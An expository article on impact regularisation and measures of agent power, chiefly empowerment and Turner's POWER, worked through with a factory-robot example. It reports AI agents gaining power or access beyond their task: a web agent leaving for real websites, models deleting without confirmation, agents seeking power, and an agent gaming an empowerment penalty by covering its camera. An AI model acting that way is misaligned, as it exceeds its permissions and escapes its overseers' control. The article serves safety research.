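# Measures of agent power and their use in impact regularisation

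## Side effects, penalties and what is meant by power

Impact regularisation is a family of methods for keeping an artificial agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The designer sets a task, picks a quantity that the agent's behaviour might disturb, and subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the disturbance. In several of the best-known versions, that quantity is a kind of power, meaning what the agent is able to bring about. The subject therefore involves a measurement problem (how to put a number on an agent's power) and a safety problem (whether penalising changes in that number makes the agent behave better).

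Suppose a factory robot is rewarded only for delivering boxes from one end of a hall to the other, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Knocking the vase over saves the robot a step and loses it no reward, so the behaviour that earns the most reward includes breaking the vase. The breakage is a side effect, which is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for and its stated reward does not count. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where a robot pushes past the vase with a box. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a factory assistant might wreck expensive equipment or injure a worker for the same reason.

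Amodei and colleagues noted that penalising the robot for breaking vases would protect the vase, but that the robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls. A reward that covers a few features of a large environment gives zero weight to all the others, and an agent that maximises it will sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain at the task. The list of penalties also has to grow with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with an AI that makes paperclips and add clauses against killing people, imprisoning them, and making them less happy or less free, none of which a weak system needs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that designers can usually describe the task, since it is why they built the system, but struggle to specify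 everything that should stay as it is.

Language models that operate software tools now make mistakes of this sort. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that small open models deleted things without asking and repeated actions that should happen once. In one test, their base model deleted or sent things 94 times without a user's confirmation. Their remedy is in effect a list that gives every tool a label, such as "read" or "destructive", and they train the model to ask before a destructive call. Labelling every tool is feasible in an office environment with 18 tools, and the method worked well there, but a factory hall has no such labels. The model also lost much of the habit on tools absent from the training data, because it had learned to associate the habit with the tools' names. Putting the labels in the tool descriptions helped only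 a little.

### States, actions and attainable utility

Researchers usually state these problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decision-making. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A *state* is a situation the agent can face, such as the robot being at the near wall with the box in its grip and the vase upright. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as stepping forward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go straight ahead to the far wall, then put the box down". A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The robot gets 1 for putting the box down at the far wall and 0 for anything else.

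Discounting multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and the robot goes straight through the vase, it delivers the box with its third action, two steps after the first, and the delivery is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start. Going round the vase takes one more action, which lowers this to 0.9³ = 0.729.

The *attainable utility* of a goal, also called its optimal value, is the highest expected discounted reward an agent could get from a given state by pursuing that goal. For the delivery goal at the start, it is 0.81. A *Q-value*, written Q(s,a), is the attainable utility if the agent first takes action a in state s. Stepping straight ahead has a Q-value of 0.81, and turning aside has 0.729. The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing. Its Q-value here is also 0.729, since the robot loses one step and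 can then go straight through the vase.

An agent also has an attainable utility for goals that nobody gave it. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is standing. While the vase is whole, the robot's attainable utility for this goal is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. If the vase breaks and the robot can't mend it, the attainable utility falls to 0.

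### The penalty and its weight

Nearly all the proposals have the same outline, which Lindner and colleagues write, in slightly different symbols, as

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R(s) is the reward that the designer specified, b is the baseline (the state or course of events with which the agent's effect is compared, a choice that causes trouble of its own), and d is the measured distance between the two. The penalty weight λ sets how much the distance counts against the task.

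The robot's behaviour depends on the penalty weight λ. Suppose the designer's measure assigns 1 to a broken vase and 0.5 to a delivered box, since moving the box is also a change, and the penalty for each change applies once, on the step where it happens. With λ = 0.05, the route through the vase is worth about 0.74 and the detour 0.71, so the robot breaks the vase. With λ = 0.5, the route through the vase is worth 0.11 and the detour 0.55, so the robot takes the detour. With λ = 3, both routes have negative value and the robot stays at the wall. The robot delivers the box without breaking the vase for any λ between roughly 0.08 and 2.

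The width of that range depends on the measure. If the delivery scores 1 and breaking the vase scores 0.05, as they might under a measure of displaced mass, the usable values of λ run only from about 0.62 to 1. If breaking the vase scores 0, no value of λ makes the robot both deliver the box and spare the vase.

Turner tested a penalty on changes in attainable utility in small grid worlds. When the penalty's weight, λ, was small, the agent went back to pushing a crate into a corner, where it could not be retrieved. When λ exceeded 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing ended the episode, which left it unable to pursue any other goal, and the penalty for that outweighed the reward. Turner advises starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the early errors are failures to act. As a further safeguard, Armstrong and Levinstein cap the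 reward for the task but not the penalty, so that a huge success can never offset a huge disruption.

Before 2016, people discussed the idea informally under the name of low-impact agents. The web page *low impact* illustrates it with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose self-replicating broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full. Amodei and colleagues then listed side effects first among five practical problems in AI safety. They considered penalising distance from the starting state, but saw that such an agent would resist every change, including changes other people were making. They suggested instead comparison with a passive policy, a penalty learned over many tasks, and a penalty on influence itself. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a manuscript dated 2015, compared the world containing the AI with a world in which the AI was never switched on. They wanted to describe both worlds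 with millions or even billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, hoping that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Grid worlds for testing side effects appeared in 2017, followed by penalties based on which states an agent can reach or which utilities it can attain. *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals, describes itself as a descendant of this work.

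### Power as ability

A long list of physical variables doesn't settle how much each one should count, and physical size is a bad guide. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an argument about orbits. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have moved the Earth very slightly, and that within a billion years the planets will be far from their present paths. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human being would be a tiny effect in comparison. Physically small changes, such as the loss of a password, can also matter enormously. Chaotic processes add another difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast and so tips a close election. They don't want that to count as high impact, since nobody could have predicted it and a hundred other small events might have done the same.

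Many researchers therefore measure how a change affects an agent's abilities. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) adopts the dispositional view from philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals have become harder to achieve. Power doesn't have to be used to count, so a fortune that sits in the bank for fifty years is still power the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who likewise calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality". In an MDP, attainable utility expresses how well the agent could do at one goal, so the agent's power depends on its attainable utility across many goals.

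In ordinary political talk, "power" more often means power over other people. The same entry cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Theorists disagree about how the two notions are related. Lukes, in later work, treated power over others as one kind of ability, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg thought it a mistake to merge them. The measures of agent power in this field are measures of ability, and a robot alone on a planet could score very high on them. Other people are modelled as part of the environment. If the factory robot can give orders to the night shift, it can bring about more outcomes. A measure of ability may count those extra outcomes, but it does not separately record that people are obeying.

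Impact penalties take power into account for two reasons. The first is that a powerful position makes large effects possible, even if none has happened yet. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot has no plan to use the water there, people would rather it left the bucket outside, since a fault or a badly written reward would do far more damage with the bucket than without it. This is a greater concern if instrumental convergence holds, meaning that some means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. Even agents with quite harmless tasks would then tend to acquire power.

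The other reason is that, as Turner argues, a change in what can still be achieved may track harm already done better than physical change does. Paint on the factory floor hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine prevents every product it could have made. Moving a heavy box shifts more matter than breaking a vase, but somebody can carry the box back. This matters because designers rewrite a robot's reward after they notice a mistake, and the new reward is useless if the old one has already led the robot to destroy what the new reward concerns. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected goal will be, but an agent that keeps many goals within reach has at least some chance of keeping that one.

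These reasons support different penalties. The bucket increases what the robot can do and the broken vase reduces it, so a penalty only on losses of ability would not discourage the bucket, and a penalty only on gains would not discourage breaking the vase. In the second argument, the people in the factory lose the vase, but the formula usually uses the robot's own attainable utility as a stand-in for theirs.

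### A junction with k outcomes

One small environment is enough to compare the measures. An agent stands at a junction with k exits, each leading with certainty, in one step, to a different permanent outcome. These outcomes are terminal states of the MDP, meaning that every action available there leaves the agent where it is. For the factory robot, k = 3 might represent three doors, to the loading bay, the paint shop and the scrapyard, each of which locks permanently behind it.

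In the plain version, the agent must go through one of the doors. If a penalty requires a no-op, the agent can also do nothing, which keeps it at the junction for another step. The junction gives no reward, so waiting only delays what comes next. A goal is a reward function that assigns each of the k rooms a number between 0 and 1, which the agent collects on every step it spends there. The reward the agent can attain for a given goal depends on the highest of the k numbers while it is at the junction, and only on its room's number once it has gone through a door.

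The number of exits, k, can also change. It falls from 3 to 2 if someone bricks up the door to the paint shop, or rises to 4 if the robot instead finds a key to a fourth door. Neither event affects the robot's task if it was already heading for the loading bay.

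## Empowerment: power as the range of outcomes an agent can select

The robot at the junction has more power than one that has locked itself into the scrapyard, because it can still select among three outcomes. Empowerment measures this power in bits. It treats the agent's actions as messages sent and the later state of the world as the message received, and measures the most information that could be transmitted this way.

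In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure as an all-purpose utility function for animals and robots. They observed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all provide options, and that strategy in the board game Othello improved when players began to count the moves open to them. Counting an agent's possible actions isn't quite enough, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for messages sent over unreliable lines, accounts for both.

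### Mutual information and channel capacity

The entropy of a random quantity Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain its value is. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which gives 1 bit for a fair coin, 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes and 0 for a certainty. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity, X, reduces the uncertainty about another:

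I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a friend's report of it over the telephone. If the friend is truthful and the line is clear, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the friend makes up the report without looking at the coin, it is 0 bits.

A channel is anything that turns a signal x into a received signal y with fixed probabilities p(y|x). How much information gets through also depends on the sender, since someone who sends the same signal every time conveys nothing even over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by assuming that the sender uses each signal with the best possible frequency:

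C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an agent. The signal is a sequence of n actions, and the received signal is what the agent senses when the sequence is over. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aⁿ is the action sequence that starts from s at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later. The agent never has to act out the maximising distribution. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, the quantity describes influence that the agent could have. A robot that always goes to the loading bay has the same empowerment at the junction as a robot that picks its door by rolling dice.

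The formula assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a later version by Capdepuy, in which the agent can react to what it observes as it acts. Feedback can then raise the agent's empowerment. For example, a robot that notices it has slipped into the wrong aisle can turn back.

The original measure also counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability doesn't raise the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world with a box in the middle that the agent can push. Squares near the box score highest when the agent can see it. If the agent can't see the box, every square scores the same, even though the agent can still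 push it. An agent penalised for empowerment measured this way could therefore lower its score by covering its own camera. Later AI safety authors mostly use the state of the environment instead of the sensor reading, so that unseen effects count too.

### Empowerment at the junction

If chance plays no part, an agent's actions determine the outcome and H(S|A) is 0. Mutual information is then highest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. At the plain junction this is log₂ k, or about 1.58 bits for three doors. Bricking up the paint shop would lower it to 1 bit, while finding the key to a fourth door instead would raise it to 2. Once the robot has gone through a door, its empowerment is 0. If the robot can also wait, staying at the junction is one more outcome, and its empowerment there becomes log₂(k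 + 1).

Because of the logarithm, each new option adds less empowerment than the one before. The fourth door adds 0.42 bits, but a 101st would add only 0.014. A penalty proportional to empowerment would therefore increase very little when an agent that already has many options acquires another.

Now suppose the robot's steering is faulty. It goes through the door it aims for with probability 0.8 and through each of the other two with probability 0.1. The doors are symmetrical, so the best distribution aims for each of them equally often, and the robot ends up in each room a third of the time. H(S) is then log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Once the aim is fixed, the remaining uncertainty is

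H(S|A) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.258 + 0.664 = 0.922 bits

and empowerment is 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits. Three doors that the robot hits four times in five are worth less, on this measure, than two doors that it never misses.

The best distribution can be uneven. Suppose the robot reliably reaches the loading bay and the paint shop, but aiming for the scrapyard sends it to one of those two at random. The mutual information is 0.667 bits if the robot aims for all three equally often, but rises to 1 bit, the robot's empowerment, if it chooses only the first two, equally often. For harder cases, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from an even distribution and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive results.

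If states vary continuously, the model has to include noise. *C-STEP* (2026) points out that an agent that can stop at any exact position could encode unlimited information in where it stops, so its empowerment is infinite in every state. The paper's remedy is to use the logarithm of the volume of reachable states.

### Penalising empowerment

Researchers had mostly used empowerment as a reward, which tends to make agents avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues suggested subtracting it from the reward instead, which in the notation of impact penalties gives R(s) − λ · Eₙ(s). The aim was to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do harm, as a cleaning robot could if it carried a bucket of water among electronics. An agent in a locked room would gain empowerment by taking the key, so the penalty discourages it from doing so. Amodei and colleagues also explained why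 the idea would not work as written.

The main counterexample in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. An agent that can either press it or leave it alone can bring about only two outcomes, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit, regardless of the number of houses. A switch for one desk lamp also gives 1 bit. A panel that lets the agent set 20 desk lamps independently gives 20 bits, since the lamps have 2²⁰ possible combinations. A penalty proportional to empowerment would therefore be twenty times as large for the lamps as for the button.

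The opposite error arises when somebody in the environment records everything the agent does. Suppose a robot in a bare locked room can either nod or wave at each step, and always returns to the same posture. After ten steps the room looks the same whatever the robot did, so its empowerment is 0. If a clerk in the room writes down each gesture, there are 2¹⁰ possible sets of notes, one for each sequence. The robot now has 10 bits of empowerment, the maximum for ten choices between two actions, although its gestures have no other effect. Under the original definition, this happens only if the robot can read the notes. Salge and colleagues describe such a case, in which an agent that senses all its own past actions has the same maximal empowerment everywhere.

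A designer could fix the clerk example by leaving the notebook out of the state description. But the designer would then have to decide which changes matter, and a general measure was appealing because it would avoid that decision. Software agents would face this problem constantly, because most computer systems log what their users do.

Amodei and colleagues add that the penalty can encourage damage. While a vase is whole, the robot can choose whether it ends up whole or broken, which adds 1 bit to the robot's empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that bit and the penalty for it. Likewise, a robot at the junction can reduce its penalty to zero by going through any door, whether it leads to the scrapyard or the loading bay. Despite these faults, they found it encouraging that such a simple measure could capture a very general notion of influence, and they left better variants to future research.

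### The choice of horizon

Empowerment also depends on n, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 squares, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. At five steps it has 3,125 action sequences, but these lead to only 11 squares from the worst positions and 46 from the best. Empowerment therefore ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits and is highest in the central parts of the maze. At one step, an agent in a small locked room can score as high as one in an open field. At 100 steps, the agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so every square scores 6.64 bits.

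Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the discount rate γ, which already settles how much later outcomes matter to the agent. In one of their examples, empowerment changes according to whether n is even or odd, so it doesn't settle down as the horizon grows. A variant of the junction behaves in the same way. Suppose the three doors don't lock, each room has no other exit, and the robot has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it is in one of three rooms, which gives 1.58 bits. After an even number it is always back at the junction, which gives 0. (If the robot may wait, the oscillation disappears.)

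Turner and colleagues also compare two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one offers more control. For example, a robot in each of two buildings first takes the left or right corridor and then ends up in the left or right room. In the first building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, while in the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. In either building, the robot can reach two positions after one step and two after the next, so its empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But if it has something to collect in the left corridor and a delivery for the right room, it can do both only in the second building.

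*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) offers a partial answer, discounted empowerment. It adds up the channel capacities for many horizons, giving longer ones less weight, so there is no need to pick a single n. This deals with the oscillating junction but can't separate the two buildings, whose capacities are equal at every horizon. To separate them, the measure would have to count whole paths instead of end states, which would give the connected building 2 bits and the other 1. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted along those lines. Turner later wrote, with some caution, that POWER "seems better" than empowerment.

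### Effective empowerment in language-model agents

Computing empowerment means considering every action sequence, and with five actions there are almost ten million sequences of length ten. For an agent that acts by writing text, no such list is feasible. The maximum may also be far above anything the agent would actually achieve. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore measure effective empowerment, which is the influence an agent has under its actual policy. It is the average, over the states s that the agent visits, of

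I(a; s* | s)

where a is the action the agent takes in s, and s* is a later state. The delay before s* is random, and each further step has γ times the weight of the step before. The formula has no maximum in it, and the agent's own habits determine how often each action occurs.

A robot that always goes to the loading bay has an effective empowerment of 0 at the junction, because an action that is never in doubt carries no information. For the same reason, an unspent fortune adds nothing to effective empowerment. Song and colleagues vary the agents' actions by giving them different goals in different runs. If a robot is ordered to each of the three rooms equally often and obeys, its action and the room it enters share 1.58 bits of information. The figure is the same if the robot consistently muddles its orders, taking every loading-bay delivery to the paint shop, every paint-shop delivery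 to the scrapyard and every scrapyard delivery to the loading bay. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that swapping which outcome goes with which goal can make every goal unattainable without changing the mutual information between goals and outcomes.

Effective empowerment is hard to estimate from text because many sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts strings would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. Song and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They then train small neural networks to pick out the true later observation from among observations taken from other runs, first using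 the current observation alone and then using both the observation and the action. The difference between the two scores measures how much the action helps to predict the future. The average difference, calculated without using rewards or goals, is the estimate of effective empowerment.

They first tested the method on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could also compute effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between estimated and computed values was 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would mean an identical ordering). The method still worked well when a language model reworded the grid descriptions, but in one comparison with reworded Tower of Hanoi descriptions, the average estimate was 0.025 bits and the computed value was 0.295. Across GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, agents with more effective empowerment generally earned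 more reward in the two games. When the agents could not reason step by step before acting, their effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of mock websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of site. On three of them, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the difficulty there lay in reasoning about prices. The comparison covers only four models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the three OpenAI models completed just 5% to 17% of the tasks on any site. With all four sites pooled, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but the best of five simpler statistics, such as how widely an agent's visits were spread, reached only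 0.16.

Some of the failures resemble the old counterexamples. On the mock Reddit site, Qwen left for real websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages in return. Like the clerk's notebook, the error messages recorded the agent's choices even though the agent hadn't changed anything that mattered.

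The highest-scoring moments matter more for safety. Song and colleagues altered one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The estimator was given no information that logging in was important, and the task didn't reward it, so such a monitor might detect an agent gaining access that its designers had not thought to list. However, the comparison covers only login attempts, and a useful monitor would also have to give low scores to the many harmless actions that open new pages.

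### Variety without value

Empowerment measures the variety of outcomes an agent can select, which often correlates with its ability to attain goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome could be somebody's goal. They ranked the states in each environment by a person's empowerment there, and again by a score based on the person's chances of attaining each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58.

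The relation breaks down when much of the variety is useless. In another of their examples, a robot decides which of two control panels will work for a person who has one of four goals. One panel has a button for each goal. The other has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the useful panel, the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The useless panel therefore gives the person much higher empowerment, although it leaves every goal out of reach.

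Song and colleagues make the same point with job offers: one good offer can put a person in a stronger position than several poor ones. At the factory, bricking up either the loading bay or the scrapyard reduces the robot's empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1, even if almost all its future tasks end at the loading bay. Distinguishing these losses requires a set of goals and a judgement of how likely each goal is. POWER, which averages attainable utility over many goals, includes both.

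## POWER: ability averaged over many goals

Suppose the factory robot knows that an order will arrive tomorrow, but not what the order will be. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains POWER by imagining a person in a similar position. Someone who will soon have a goal, but doesn't yet know which, would do well to save money, make friends and learn about subjects that are likely to matter, because these help with most goals. POWER, which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures how good an agent's position is when its goal is still unknown. It is an average of attainable utility over many goals, with two corrections.

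### From attainable utility to POWER

For a single goal, given by a reward function R, V*(s,γ) stands for the attainable utility from state s. The next ingredient is a probability distribution D, which says how likely each goal is. Averaging over it gives

E over R from D of [V*(s,γ)]

The agent in this calculation learns its goal before it acts. At the junction with three doors, it learns which room gives the most reward and then goes there. If it had to pick a door before learning its goal, it could expect no more reward than an average room gives.

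Turner and colleagues found two faults in this plain average. One is that it includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent cannot control. Suppose γ = 0.5, one robot is locked in the paint shop, and another is outside with the paint-shop door as its only way forward. Neither has any choice. If the paint shop gives a reward of r per step, the robot inside gets r + r/2 + r/4 + ..., which is 2r. The robot outside starts one step later and gets only r. The plain average therefore makes the robot inside look twice as able. Subtracting R(s), the reward of the present state, leaves both robots with r.

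The plain average also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A robot that will collect 1 on every future step attains 9 from those steps if γ = 0.9 and 99 if γ = 0.99, although its situation is the same. The discount weights on future steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step. With both corrections, the definition is

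POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E over R from D of [V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

The result is in units of reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly enough with γ to have a limit at both ends. The limit at γ = 0 is the average of the best reward the agent can expect on its next step, and the limit at γ = 1 is the average of the best reward per step that it can sustain in the long run.

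### POWER at the junction

Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once the robot knows its goal, it goes to the room with the highest number, M, and collects M on every step from then on. These rewards are worth M × γ/(1−γ) at the junction. The correction factor cancels the γ/(1−γ), so the POWER of the junction is the average value of M.

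All k numbers fall below x with probability xᵏ, so M exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. The average of M is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which gives

POWER = 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1)

POWER is 1/2 with one door, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. Empowerment at the same junction is log₂ k, where k is the number of doors.

| Doors (k) | Empowerment, log₂ k (bits) | POWER, k/(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
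| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 3.322 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 6.644 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 9.966 | 0.999 |

POWER levels off because it depends on the reward in the best available room, which cannot exceed 1. With 100 doors, the best room's reward already averages 0.99, and another 900 doors can add only 0.009. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the robot can tell apart and select, so every doubling of k adds one bit. Each extra door adds less to both measures, but the gains in POWER shrink much faster, from 0.05 for the fourth door to about 0.0001 for the 101st. With goals distributed in this way, a penalty on gains in POWER would barely penalise an agent that had a hundred good options and acquired nine hundred more.

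Being able to wait at the junction raises empowerment but leaves POWER at k/(k+1), because no goal rewards staying there. If goals could also reward the junction, waiting would count as another outcome, and POWER with three doors would rise from 3/4 to 4/5.

Empowerment and POWER can rank two situations in opposite orders. The robot with faulty steering had less empowerment than a robot with two doors that it never misses. On average, the best of three random rewards is 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/4. If the faulty robot aims for the best room, it gets there with probability 0.8 and enters each of the others with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.675. The reliable robot with two doors can expect 0.667. Steering errors destroy a lot of information, which lowers empowerment, but the wrong room still gives some reward, so the faulty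 robot has slightly higher POWER.

Turner and colleagues chose their examples of disagreement between POWER and empowerment to show empowerment at a disadvantage. In the version of the junction where the robot must shuttle in and out of unlocked rooms, empowerment never converges. The robot spends every other step at the junction, which gives no reward, so POWER is 0.75/(1+γ) and converges to 0.375 as γ approaches 1. POWER also distinguishes the two buildings, each with two corridors and two rooms, that had equal empowerment. Suppose the corridors and rooms all have random rewards and the robot stays in the room it reaches. With γ = 0.5, its POWER is 0.667 where each corridor leads to both rooms, but 0.617 where each leads only to the room on its own side, because choosing a high-reward corridor may then force it into a low-reward room.

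Turner conjectures that the two measures are still linked in deterministic environments with a terminal state. If an agent can select among many states at some horizon, its POWER can't be at the minimum. But the guarantee is weak. For three doors and γ = 0.9, one-step empowerment guarantees a POWER of only 0.525, while the true value is 0.75.

### Bounds and patience

POWER cannot exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. When rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, POWER also has a minimum, the average reward of a single state. Turner proves that, for γ strictly between 0 and 1 and rewards that vary continuously, only an agent with no choices has this minimum POWER. With uniform rewards, a robot locked in the scrapyard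 therefore has a POWER of 1/2, whereas its empowerment is 0. The 1/2 reflects how far an arbitrary goal is satisfied by accident, on average, rather than any ability the robot retains. Comparing the POWER of different states is therefore more informative than looking at the value for one state.

If an agent can get from each of two states to the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most

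(c − b)(1 − γ)

where rewards lie between b and c. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose only a step. With rewards from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.5 when γ = 0.5, and at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. In the limit γ = 1, Turner shows, POWER is the same everywhere in an environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other. For a patient agent, then, carrying a box across the hall and back barely registers, while locking a door for good can register strongly. That is roughly the distinction that a measure of side effects should make.

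Turner also proves that a completely patient agent (γ = 1) cannot expect any action to raise its POWER, because whatever it could do afterwards was already within its reach. Suppose the robot can fetch a key to a fourth door from a nearby shelf. At γ = 1, its POWER is already 4/5 while the key is on the shelf, so taking the key adds nothing. Its POWER would rise only if somebody else delivered a key that the robot had no way of getting.

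At lower values of γ, an agent does gain POWER by getting closer to its options. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, two forced steps from the three-door junction, with random rewards along the way. Its POWER at the start is (1 − γ²) × 1/2 + γ² × 3/4. For γ = 0.9 that is about 0.70, so walking to the junction gains the robot nearly 0.05. For γ = 0.99 the gain is 0.005. The discount rate thus determines how strongly a measure based on POWER responds when an agent gathers resources that were already available to it.

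### When an action seeks POWER

Under Turner and colleagues' definition, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ in state s if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants or intends, so a robot that moves into a position with higher POWER by accident has still taken a POWER-seeking action.

Whether an agent is seeking POWER can change from one step to the next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post that explains the theory informally, gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown seeks POWER by stealing the money and then gives it up by burning it, so it makes little sense to ask whether the clown gained power overall.

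It can also change with the discount rate. The same post describes two flatmates who agree that one will choose tonight's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. Which flatmate has more POWER depends on γ. The factory version is a choice between a room with two doors and a passage that leads, one step later, to a room with three. The two-door room has a POWER of 2/3 whatever γ is. The passage has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from 1/2 towards 3/4 as γ goes from 0 towards 1. Entering the passage seeks more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

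An agent that always took the most POWER-seeking action would rarely accomplish anything. At the junction, a robot that can wait keeps a POWER of 3/4 by waiting, but its POWER drops to 1/2 if it goes through any door, including the one it was told to use. The forum post compares POWER to money, which people gain in order to spend. Separate theorems about instrumental convergence address whether most goals favour gaining POWER.

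### Which goals, and how likely

Every number so far depends on the choice of D. This lets POWER, unlike empowerment, distinguish between bricking up the loading bay and bricking up the scrapyard. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 per step in one room and nothing elsewhere. The loading bay is the target for 90% of goals, and the paint shop and the scrapyard are the targets for 5% each. The POWER of the open junction is 1, because the robot can reach every target. It falls to 0.95 if the scrapyard is bricked up and to 0.10 if the loading bay is.

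Under goals of this type, the levelling off in the table also disappears. If N rooms are equally likely to be the target and the robot can reach k of them, its POWER is k/N, and each new door adds as much as the last. The levelling off comes from assuming that rewards are spread independently over all the rooms, which makes it likely that one of the first few will be nearly as good as the best.

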